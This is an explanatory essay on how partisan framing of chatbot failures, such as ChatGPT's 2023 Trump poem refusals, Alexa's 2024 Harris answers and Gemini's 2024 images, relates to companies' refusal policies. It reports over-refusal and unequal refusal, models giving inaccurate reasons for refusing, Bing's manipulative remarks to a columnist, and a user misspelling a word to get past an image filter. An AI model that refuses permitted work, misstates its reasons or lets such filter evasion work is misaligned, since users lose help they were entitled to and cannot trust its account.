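# How culture-war framing of AI safety failures shapes pressure on what chatbots refuse

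## How chatbots refuse, and how a failure becomes a partisan issue

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini do most of what users ask but refuse some requests, wholly or partly. Some refusals are deliberate, since no large company wants its chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Others are mistakes, and chatbots also make mistakes by answering requests they should have refused. A company's refusal policy is its rules on what its models should refuse, plus the training, filters and instructions used to apply those rules.

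In the United States, part of the argument over chatbots' refusal policies has run along party lines since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Critics, mostly on the right, use the label "woke AI" for systems they see as built to favour progressive views. They have applied it both to one-sided refusals and to the historically false "diverse" pictures that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024, although these faults have different technical causes. Judging whether the political argument changed what chatbots refuse requires knowing how refusals are produced, because a company can alter some parts of that process within hours and others only by retraining a model.

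### Where a refusal comes from

Take a small request: a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a well-known senator.

The model's training may already determine how it responds. After a model learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, its developer trains it further to favour some kinds of answer over others. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one method, which rewards the model for answers closer to traits the company has written down in advance. One of those traits is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model trained this way might decline the joke, or write a mild one, even though the company never wrote a rule about senators.

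OpenAI publishes the rules it trains towards in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules rank highest. No user can override them, and most of them forbid something. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, users' requests, and finally "guidelines" that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example similar to the senator joke. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse.

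However, chatbots do not always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, found 84 per cent adherence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI says gaps between rules and behaviour arise because training lags behind new rules and because a model can apply what it learned in situations where nobody meant it to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are now old, but these causes are not specific to them.

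The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. Prompts collected in Anthropic's *System Prompts* have included a line under which Claude "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". A model whose training allows jokes about senators may still refuse to write them because of that line. The operator can change the line without retraining the model. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can substantially change Claude's answers, though it is not foolproof. Companies that build on someone else's model can add their own restrictions, so a bank's help bot may avoid politics altogether. OpenAI gives these developers wide latitude because it expects those who are too strict with their users to lose out to competitors.

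Filters are separate programs that check the text going into a model or coming out of it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe ChatGPT as a GPT model combined with OpenAI's moderation filter. A user appears to see an answer only if the model writes it and the filter lets it pass. They ran 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues through the filter, which flagged 2.4 per cent. Of the flagged content, 81.5 per cent was flagged for violence. One flagged text about Joe Biden's family mentioned the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. The filter could also flag a joke about a senator that mentions a hunting accident, even after the model had written it.

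The usage policy, by contrast, is a contract that sets out what customers may not use the model for, whether or not the model itself would refuse. One joke would hardly ever breach such a policy, but ten thousand written for a network of fake accounts might, even though the model could produce every one. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy covering the Pentagon's use of Claude as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the department used the model. The limits in that policy led to the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. The government version of Claude did have a monitor, but it only recorded risk scores and could not block anything, whereas the safeguards on the commercial version can sometimes intervene.

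Training, the system prompt and filters can all produce the same polite apology, and outsiders often cannot tell which one caused a refusal. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the published system prompts for Claude, has pointed out that crucial portions remain unpublished. The reason a model gives for refusing is also poor evidence of the cause. Dai and colleagues also asked the models to repeat the Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70 per cent of its refusals. It gave that reason for declining to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

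### Four kinds of failure

Public argument often merges four failures that call for different repairs.

Over-refusal means declining a request that is harmless or that the company's own rules allow. In the Wikipedia test, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. These rates are low, but encyclopaedia articles contain very little that any policy forbids. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the same problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

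Unequal refusal means declining to do for one political side what the model does for the other. In September 2024, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa declined to answer when users asked why they should vote for Donald Trump, but listed reasons when they asked the same about Kamala Harris. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites a source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. The source said Amazon had written manual overrides, which return a stock refusal to certain questions, for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris, because so few people asked about her. By the source's account, Alexa received 225 requests about Harris between 21 July and 2 September, against 14,000 about Trump. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), which drew on internal documents, traced the incident to software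 meant to make Alexa smarter. The two accounts are compatible, since the new software could have produced an answer that no override blocked. However, the override explanation rests on one unnamed person's report of what Amazon told a committee that was questioning it, and Amazon had good reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

A chatbot can show political bias without refusing a request. It may write jokes about two senators but make one affectionate and the other harsh. Anthropic gives the example of a model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and offers only bullet points for its opposite. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts political refusals as one of five forms of bias, alongside dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and covering one side more fully. In OpenAI's tests of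 its own models, refusals were rare and most of the bias took other forms, so a company could eliminate refusals and leave most of the bias in place. Anthropic scores refusals separately from even-handedness, which it defines as equal help, of equal quality, for opposing sides. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 5 per cent of political requests and scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 3 per cent and scored 94 per cent.

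Harmful compliance is the reverse of over-refusal. It occurs when a model does something it should have declined. OpenAI's examples are instructions for self-harm and advice that helps a user carry out a violent act. In the case of the senator, the model might write a "joke" that contains a home address and a threat. Reducing harmful compliance can increase over-refusal, since a stricter filter tends to catch more innocent jokes along with more threats. Developers therefore test for both. In a 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, helping with legitimate election requests and declining harmful ones, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time.

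A company can fix unequal refusal by having its assistant either answer both requests or refuse both. Amazon chose to refuse both. It added an override for Harris, after which Alexa also declined to give reasons to vote for her. Users who wanted reasons to vote for Trump still couldn't get them from Alexa.

### What a gap in refusals can prove

In a hypothetical test, someone writes ten requests for jokes about Republican senators and ten matching requests about Democrats, changing only the name and the party.

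| Invented example | Requests | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about Republicans | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Jokes about Democrats | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The chatbot treated the two sides unequally on those requests that day, but this doesn't establish whether it does so in general. If party made no difference and the eight refusals fell at random among the twenty requests, six or more would land on the Republican side 8.5 per cent of the time. Counting gaps of the same size in the other direction, chance would produce a result this lopsided 17 per cent of the time. A test that accounts for the pairing of requests gives between 12.5 and 29 per cent, depending on which pairs the refusals fall in. With 100 requests a side, the same refusal rates would arise by chance less than once in a million.

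More requests would not fix every weakness. Models vary from one run to the next, so a tester should repeat each request many times. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the article on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the earlier rounds. Matching prompts is also difficult because names carry associations. The name of a senator who has survived a shooting, for example, may set off a violence filter when a colleague's name would not. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-4.1 refused articles about Biden more often than articles about Trump or Harris, but it cited length in most of its refusals, so the ranking may reflect the articles as much as the politicians.

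If the gap remained after all this, it would be good evidence of unequal refusal. It would not show which layer produced the gap, whether anyone intended it, or whether the twelve jokes the chatbot did write were equally kind. It also would not show the right number of refusals, which might be two on each side, or six, or none.

### One failure, four frames

Most people learn of such a failure from a headline or a politician's letter, whose writer has already chosen what to stress. Communication scholars call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and often several of these. The paper cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about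 a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people, 72 per cent of subjects chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when they described the same programme as letting 400 die.

Within weeks, Amazon and members of Congress had framed the Alexa failure in at least four ways. Amazon presented it as a bug. Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship* quotes the company's spokesperson calling it "an error that was quickly fixed". Senator Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, presented it as bias. In a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Graham (2024) called it "exhibit A", in many conservatives' minds, of a tech industry that favours liberal causes. The same letter also presented it as a danger, referring to Amazon's technology "interfering in the election".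 Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, presented it as censorship. He wrote that Amazon might be "selectively censoring information", asked whether the company had corresponded with executive branch officials about it, and pointed to a subpoena the committee had issued the year before.

All four frames are based on the same pair of answers, and each leaves something out. Calling the incident a bug ignores that Amazon was deciding by hand which candidates Alexa would discuss. Calling it bias or censorship doesn't account for the override on Biden, which had also blocked the case for a Democrat, though the two politicians may not have known about that override when they wrote.

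Graham and Jordan's use of "bias" and "censorship" is culture-war framing because it presents a failure as an attack by one political or cultural camp on another. The danger frame need not do this, since someone who supports neither candidate could still worry about a voice assistant that gives people reasons to vote for one. The term "woke AI" conveys both a cause and a judgment, and Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, observes that a frame gains great power once people accept a term that encodes it. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. This applies to executives as well as voters, so Graham's letter shows what he wanted Amazon to think, but not whether it influenced the company.

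### When to credit framing with a change of policy

Companies revise their chatbots constantly, so some revision will follow almost any controversy. Four questions help to sort out the cause.

A controversy cannot have caused a change in refusals that came before it, and even a change that came afterwards is weak evidence by itself. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's refusal rate on articles about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent between 18 August and 1 September 2025, amid heavy news coverage of ceasefire talks over Gaza. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise, which is odd if OpenAI had adopted a new policy. In the week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills, GPT-5's refusals in the abortion category rose from zero to 20 per cent, but two articles accounted for the whole increase. OpenAI had announced no change, and the researchers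 said they could only speculate about the reason.

A company's stated reasons for a change are evidence of why it made the change, though they come from an interested party. OpenAI attributes most revisions of its Model Spec to public feedback, problems found in development, changes in its broader policies, and new products. It does not list political pressure by name, but such pressure could easily take the form of public feedback, and one of the Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm.

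When a company's change to its chatbot doesn't match what critics demanded, their framing may explain why the company acted, but not what it did. For example, critics might call for fewer refusals on one side, and the company might respond by refusing everyone.

Competition, user complaints, law or better technology can often explain a change in chatbot policy as well as politics can. For example, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company's August 2026 revision of the Spec removed guidance written for models that predated step-by-step reasoning, which better technology can explain.

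In Alexa's case, the cause of the first fix is clearer than the cause of the later audit. Fox Business reported that Amazon blocked the Harris answers within two hours of the video appearing online on 3 September. Graham wrote the next day and Jordan later in the month, so neither letter can have caused that fix. The video could have, although the people who shared it may well have been calling the answers biased already. Amazon said it was correcting an error, which fits the policy it said it already had against Alexa taking political sides. The wider audit extended the overrides from presidential candidates to all candidates and to a number of other election questions. That was more than the original fault required, and Fox Business reported it only after both letters had gone out. But after a day of national news coverage, Amazon would have had reason enough to check for similar problems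 without hearing from Congress.

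## ChatGPT and the first accusations of political bias, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began posting screenshots of requests it had declined. Alex Epstein, who writes in favour of fossil fuels, asked ChatGPT for ten paragraphs arguing that using more of them would increase human happiness, but it refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Epstein that the refusal was "unintended", according to the blog Chicago Boyz. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, tweeted that December, "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*.

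### Paired requests

In January 2023 a writer at National Review, a conservative magazine, gave ChatGPT pairs of political requests. The resulting article, *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, set off wider accusations of political bias, according to USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023). The table shows three of the magazine's pairs and the poem that other users made famous shortly afterwards.

| ChatGPT declined to write | ChatGPT wrote |
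|---|---|
| A story in which Trump beats Biden in 2020 | A story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump |
| A story about Trump losing because of voter fraud | A story about Stacey Abrams losing the 2018 Georgia governor's race because of voter suppression |
| A story about how Joe Biden is corrupt | A story about how Donald Trump is corrupt |
| A poem admiring Trump | A poem admiring Biden |

The pairs are not equally strong evidence of bias. Millions of Americans believed that Trump had won in 2020, so a developer worried about election falsehoods had a reason to treat that story differently from one about a Clinton victory. The difference in the corruption pair is harder to justify, because ChatGPT declined the Biden request partly on the ground that he "is a public figure", which is just as true of Trump.

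Fox News reported that a Twitter user called Echo Chamber was among those who posted the poem. The host Laura Ingraham showed both results on that network. One tweet about the poem, posted at the start of February, drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. Musk replied that it was "a serious concern". Altman answered that OpenAI was working to make the default settings more neutral.

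Others reproduced the result. AllSides' *Biased AI?* describes a test on 31 January from a newly created account, and the fact-checking site Snopes published its own confirmation that day. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* quoted the poem's description of Biden as "a leader with a heart of gold". ChatGPT's stated reasons for refusing to write a poem about Trump varied. One user got the reply that it had no capacity for opinions about any specific person, while AllSides got the reply that it should not glorify people associated with "divisive and controversial" actions. Neither reason explains why it wrote a poem about Biden. AllSides tried a few more names but still couldn't tell what separated the people ChatGPT would write about from those it wouldn't.

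It is less clear when the refusals stopped. Thapa (2023), in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, reported on 3 February that the problem was already fixed. But Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a mid-April check in which ChatGPT still refused, even though the prompt asked only for a poem "about" each president. By early May it would write one about Trump. OpenAI may have changed the model more than once, or the testers may have seen ordinary variation between runs.

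People who worked at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never created a rule or training to avoid Trump. Semafor suggested that human trainers had marked down incendiary answers of all kinds and that, because so much online writing about Trump is vitriolic, the model may have learned to treat his name as a warning sign. This would produce unequal refusals without anyone intending them. Semafor's explanation is a guess, however, and the denial came from inside the company suspected of bias. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had collected examples, told Semafor that some disclaimers looked "hard coded" and that someone seemed to have a thumb on the scale.

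### The slur and the bomb

On 5 February Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted a test in which a nuclear bomb would kill millions unless someone said a racial slur aloud. Goforth's *People are mad ChatGPT isn’t falling for their absurd hypotheticals* reports that the scenario also specified that nobody would hear the word, nobody else knew of the bomb, and the area could not be evacuated. Asked whether saying the slur was morally acceptable, ChatGPT answered that it was "never morally acceptable" (Villarreal 2023, *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*). Two versions of the answer circulated, and Goforth's publication, the Daily Dot, got a similar one in its own test. National Review's *Why You Can’t Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What* reports that ChatGPT gave the same answer when saying a slur would have made Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

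ChatGPT gave Sibarium the moral judgement he asked for, though a bad one, so this was not strictly a refusal. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today that OpenAI had trained the model to be sensitive about marginalised groups. The company wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racial slurs in 2016. A model that had learned too rigidly never to use slurs would give the answer Sibarium received, which few progressives would have defended.

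Musk called the exchange "Concerning". The commentator Liv Boeree wrote that it captured what people meant by "woke institutional capture". On the other side, Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* ridiculed the scenario and argued that it distracted from real harms, such as police facial recognition that had helped put innocent Black people in jail. The article barely discussed whether the answer was right, but it mentioned a complaint that would outlast the screenshots, namely that AI safety work itself was making AI "woke".

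Much of this argument came from earlier disputes over social media. Republicans had long accused technology companies of suppressing conservative posts, and USA Today reported that they now feared another Facebook. National Review described ChatGPT's refusals as an extension of the platforms' crackdowns on "misinformation". Semafor objected that this comparison was based on a misunderstanding of the technology, because people decide whether to remove a post, whereas ChatGPT's refusals emerge from training. That is a fair point about intent, but a user who gets a poem about one president and a lecture about the other has still been treated unequally.

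### OpenAI's reply

Apart from Altman's tweets, OpenAI's main response was *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published on 16 February 2023. OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints about political bias and offensive output were "valid". It said that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered and sometimes answered requests it should have refused. It denied that any bias was deliberate, calling biases "bugs, not features".

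The company also explained how they could arise. Human reviewers rated sample answers according to written guidelines, and the model generalised from those ratings to requests no reviewer had seen. OpenAI published the part of the guidelines on political and controversial topics. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the main instructions. If a user asked for an argument, ChatGPT should generally write it, unless the request was "inflammatory or dangerous". OpenAI defined that narrowly, as promoting ideas or acts that had led to massive loss of life, such as slavery or genocide. ChatGPT should also not side with a party or judge one group as good or bad.

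One of the examples was a request for "an argument for using more fossil fuels", which ChatGPT should fulfil "without qualifiers". By OpenAI's own rules, then, refusing Epstein's request was over-refusal. ChatGPT did not reliably follow the rule. In December it had given Fox News ten benefits of fossil fuels in answer to a similar question, but when Fox News asked again in early 2023, ChatGPT declined, citing "the principles of promoting sustainability". The day after OpenAI's statement, the blogger Boucher (2023) tried the published example. ChatGPT supplied the arguments, but opened with a disclaimer about taking positions and closed with a paragraph on pollution and climate change.

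OpenAI said it would give reviewers clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures, and that it was working to share aggregate demographic data about the reviewers. It was developing an upgrade to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour, even in ways the company might strongly disagree with. It was also piloting ways to take public input on the rules and exploring outside audits. That day, it released only the guidelines, which let people like Boucher compare the chatbot's behaviour with its instructions. OpenAI took this disclosure much further in May 2024 with the first draft of its Model Spec.

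### Did the accusations change the rules?

The rules were dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported that OpenAI updated them in December, drawing on lessons from the launch. The viral poem cannot have prompted either version. Epstein's complaint could conceivably have influenced the December update, since the fossil-fuel example closely resembles his request, but the example could equally have been in the rules since July.

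OpenAI's plan for customisation also predated the row. Semafor reported that the company had already been considering a personalised ChatGPT, and in January Altman had described a future in which users would write out their values for the AI to follow. The political argument may have given OpenAI a reason to announce the idea sooner.

The accusations explain OpenAI's decision to publish its guidelines better than they explain its other changes. OpenAI opened its statement by mentioning outputs that users considered "politically biased", and it chose to release its guidelines on political topics. A competing explanation is that OpenAI was responding to the behavior of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. That same week, Bing told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT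 and the new Bing*, presented the statement as part of an effort by both companies to reassure the public. Bing's behavior may well have affected the timing, but it does less to explain why OpenAI released instructions on abortion and fossil fuels.

The eventual poem about Trump is weaker evidence of the critics' influence, although it is what they had asked for. OpenAI ended up serving Trump's admirers as well as Biden's, whereas Amazon later made Alexa refuse both sides. But Brookings still found the refusal two months after the statement, and OpenAI's researchers had treated unwarranted refusals as faults since the launch. A company that wanted a more useful product would have tried to reduce them without Musk's prompting.

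### The first tests of slant

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, began giving ChatGPT political orientation questionnaires in December 2022. In the results he published in 2023, 14 of 15 tests placed its answers on the left. The Decoder quotes him as arguing that AI systems should try not to favour some political beliefs over others on questions that evidence cannot settle.

Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues in Germany put 630 political statements to ChatGPT in three preregistered experiments. Most came from German and Dutch voting advice applications, websites that match a user's opinions to parties' positions. Hartmann's university, TUM (2023), reported that ChatGPT was closest to the German Greens, with the Social Democrats close behind. The researchers called its orientation "pro-environmental, left-libertarian".

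Fabio Motoki and colleagues used the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. They gave ChatGPT the statements in 100 random orders and compared its usual answers with those it gave while impersonating a Democrat or a Republican. The usual answers looked more like the Democrat's.

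Some people who were not opponents of the left also accepted these findings. A self-described "friendly critic" of the right, writing in The American Mind (2023), called ChatGPT's early leftward skew "almost uncontroversially true". Later tests also found a leftward skew. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found both models in the libertarian-left part of the Political Compass.

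The Political Compass test has no neutral option, and people don't normally use chatbots by giving them questionnaires. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test had pushed models to pick an answer. When the team tested ten models without that pressure, three of the four GPT models never picked a valid option, and the fourth did so for only one of the 62 statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers from all ten models, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion in 95, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6.

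The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on scales running from −10 to 10. That shift was larger than the distance between Biden and Trump on the same test in 2020. When they then asked for free-form writing, such as a blog post that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and two thirds of its changes on economic questions went to the right.

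Röttger and colleagues concluded that such tests may resemble "spinning arrows" more than reliable instruments. But both models they examined stayed on the libertarian left however they rephrased the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds. It cites Rozado's later work, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models and found the direction of bias consistent across tests. The early studies are therefore decent evidence that models leaned left when forced to answer, but not of how far they leaned. They provide almost no evidence about unequal refusal, because most of them pushed the model to answer.

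### Musk's "truth-seeking" rival

Musk saw a business opportunity in the same complaints. In February 2023 The Information reported that he had approached researchers about founding a laboratory to compete with OpenAI. His stated objection to "woke" AI was that it lied. But *‘Based AI’* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that he also praised Bing that month as "based", slang for being unafraid to offend progressive opinion, after it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler.

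Musk made a fuller case in an April interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News, arguing that OpenAI was training its models to lie by making them politically correct. He proposed an alternative, "TruthGPT", that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He reasoned that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe.

The first half of this argument has some merit. A model trained to avoid offence may give false reasons for what it does, as ChatGPT seems to have done when it wrote that it had no opinions about specific people and then praised Biden. But declining to write a poem is not a lie, and truth-seeking cannot settle the many political disagreements that are about values. The second half is weaker, because a machine could find people interesting without caring about their wellbeing.

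Musk announced his company xAI in July 2023, and in November it introduced Grok, a chatbot for subscribers to his social network X. The company advertised Grok's rebellious streak and its willingness to answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems rejected. xAI was now using competitors' refusals to market its product, whereas OpenAI had treated unwarranted refusals as a fault to fix.

Grok's politics were harder to set than its tone. After the chatbot reached more subscribers in December, some complained that its answers sounded as progressive as ChatGPT's, and a Political Compass test by Rozado also placed it on the left. Musk disputed the test but promised to move Grok closer to neutral. He blamed the "woke" internet material it had learned from. In February of that year, OpenAI had also traced some of ChatGPT's biases to its training text.

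## Google's Gemini images, February 2024

A year after the dispute over ChatGPT's poems, Google faced a row over pictures. Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024) announced image generation for the company's chatbot, Bard, on 1 February. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns written descriptions into images. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals". Google changed Bard's name to Gemini that month.

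### From the first posts to the pause

The complaints multiplied around 20 February. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". He had asked for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", among others, and seemed to get mostly or only women of colour. Brown (2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, traces the controversy to another X account, @EndWokeness, which posted Gemini's pictures of America's founders and of Vikings.

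The most notorious pictures showed German soldiers of 1943. The user who posted them had typed "Solidier", a deliberate misspelling to get past a filter that blocked Nazi images, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. The fault did not depend on the misspelling. A similar request by a reporter at The Verge produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, according to Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. When CNN asked for a pope, Gemini drew a man and a woman, neither of them white (ABC7's *Google halts AI tool's ability to produce images of people after backlash*).

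Other users said Gemini refused to draw white people at all. Fox Business' *Google to pause Gemini image generation* describes several Fox News tests. When testers asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini declined because the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". When they asked for a Black person, it offered images celebrating Black achievement and then supplied Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and others. It was "hesitant" to do the same for white people, the only racial group it appeared to refuse to depict.

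Not everyone got these results. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reported that some journalists had seen Gemini refuse to draw either Black or white people, and that the magazine could not replicate users' claims about requests with no historical setting. But at least one of its tests came after Google had switched the feature off, so its failure to replicate the claims is weak evidence against them. Robertson's request for an American woman produced a set with two women who looked white. The New York Sun's *‘It’s Missing the Mark Here’* found a heavy skew against white people in its test. These reports suggest the fault was common but not constant, though the reporters ran too few tests to estimate how often it occurred.

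Google responded on Wednesday 21 February, admitting "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". On Thursday it paused the generation of all images of people. On Friday, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) explained what had gone wrong, apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

### Why Google added variety, and how it misfired

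Image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures and then draw what best fits the prompt. If 70 per cent of the pictures captioned "judge" show white men, a model that draws the most typical judge may produce a white man nearly every time, making its output more lopsided than its training pictures.

Real models have behaved much like this. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" always produced images of white people, almost always men, while "a person at social services" always produced images of people who looked like people of colour. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E drew only men as builders and only women as flight attendants. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises research by Bianchi and colleagues, who found that image models amplified existing racial and gender gaps even when the request mentioned neither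 race nor gender. Asking outright for a picture that broke the stereotype had limited effect.

A developer can try to correct this without retraining the image model, by having the chatbot rewrite requests. If a user types "a person walking a dog", the chatbot sends the image model several fuller descriptions instead, perhaps one of an elderly Black man and one of a young South Asian woman. The user sees only the pictures unless the chatbot shows its edits. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* notes that ChatGPT was already doing this when OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to it. The newsletter also gives a commercial reason: a developer with users all over the world can't tell whom a particular user expects to see, so a range of people is more likely to include someone suitable.

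The method fails when the request already determines who should be in the picture. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* contrasts "show me a judge" with "show me a judge from the 18th century". Variety suits the first request, but a rewriter that also adds it to the second will produce a false picture that nobody asked for.

The incident led Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, to work out how far accuracy and variety conflict. Their variety score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. It is 0 if a model always gives the same answer to a question and 1 if it spreads its answers equally over all *k* options. If one option is correct and the model picks it in a share *a* of cases, the score cannot exceed

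−*a* log<sub>*k*</sub> *a* − (1 − *a*) log<sub>*k*</sub>[(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)].

With four racial groups to choose from, a model that is always right scores 0 for variety, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time can score at most 0.31.

This limit does not excuse Gemini, because it applies to accuracy and variety on the same questions. A model can still draw varied dog walkers and white American founders, though it is hard to tell the two kinds of request apart. Huang and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 did notably well among the four image models they tested, none of them Google's. But they asked about present-day American statistics, so their results are a poor guide to how a model would draw a Viking.

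### What Google confirmed

Google acknowledged that it had sought variety in the people Gemini depicted. Krawczyk wrote during the controversy that the company designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would continue to do so for open-ended requests. Raghavan said that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

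He said Google's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the false pictures of soldiers and popes. He also said the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests because it misclassified them as sensitive. Only this second fault involved refusals, and if Fox's tests were typical, the model refused unequally as well as too often.

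The second explanation is less detailed than the first. Raghavan said the caution had grown "over time", but not over what period or why, and the feature had been public for only three weeks. He also did not explain why a request for a white person would seem sensitive when a request for a Black person did not. Semafor's guess about ChatGPT and Trump might apply here too, if the phrase "white people" is common in hostile or racist writing. No evidence from Google confirms this or rules it out.

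Raghavan also did not mention rewriting. He wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean rewriting requests, further training or both. Platformer stated as fact that Gemini rewrote requests, and it advertised an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why. When Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s", Gemini introduced its pictures as featuring "diverse" senators, although she had not used that word, so the addition seems to have come from the chatbot and not from Imagen 2. Rewriting is therefore the most likely explanation of the false pictures, but it remains an inference.

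Two Google leaders later went further than these first statements. In a leaked letter to staff, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable", according to Fortune (2024). Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said Google had "definitely messed up" and blamed this mostly on "not thorough testing" (Fortune (2024)).

### The same week in different outlets

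AllSides' *Google Chatbot’s A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms* (2024) rates The New York Times as leaning left. The Times opened its story with the concern that AI could add to the internet's misinformation. On the right, Townhall's *Woke Google AI Erases U.S. History* (2024) opened by saying the chatbot had proven how "ultra-woke" Google was. The table compares five other articles from the same week.

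| Article | What the headline stresses | Cause named | Who is at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business | An AI that "refuses to show images of White people" | None specific; answers vary with the user and the training data | Gemini | Google's promised fix |
| Morris, in Fortune | Complaints over "woke" and inaccurate pictures | A design meant to reflect users worldwide, as Krawczyk explained it | Google | Further tuning for historical requests |
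| Axios | "Diversity controversies" | Models that cannot tell a general request from a historical one | The whole industry, which has struggled with stereotypes for years | Better models, though critics doubt these will be enough |
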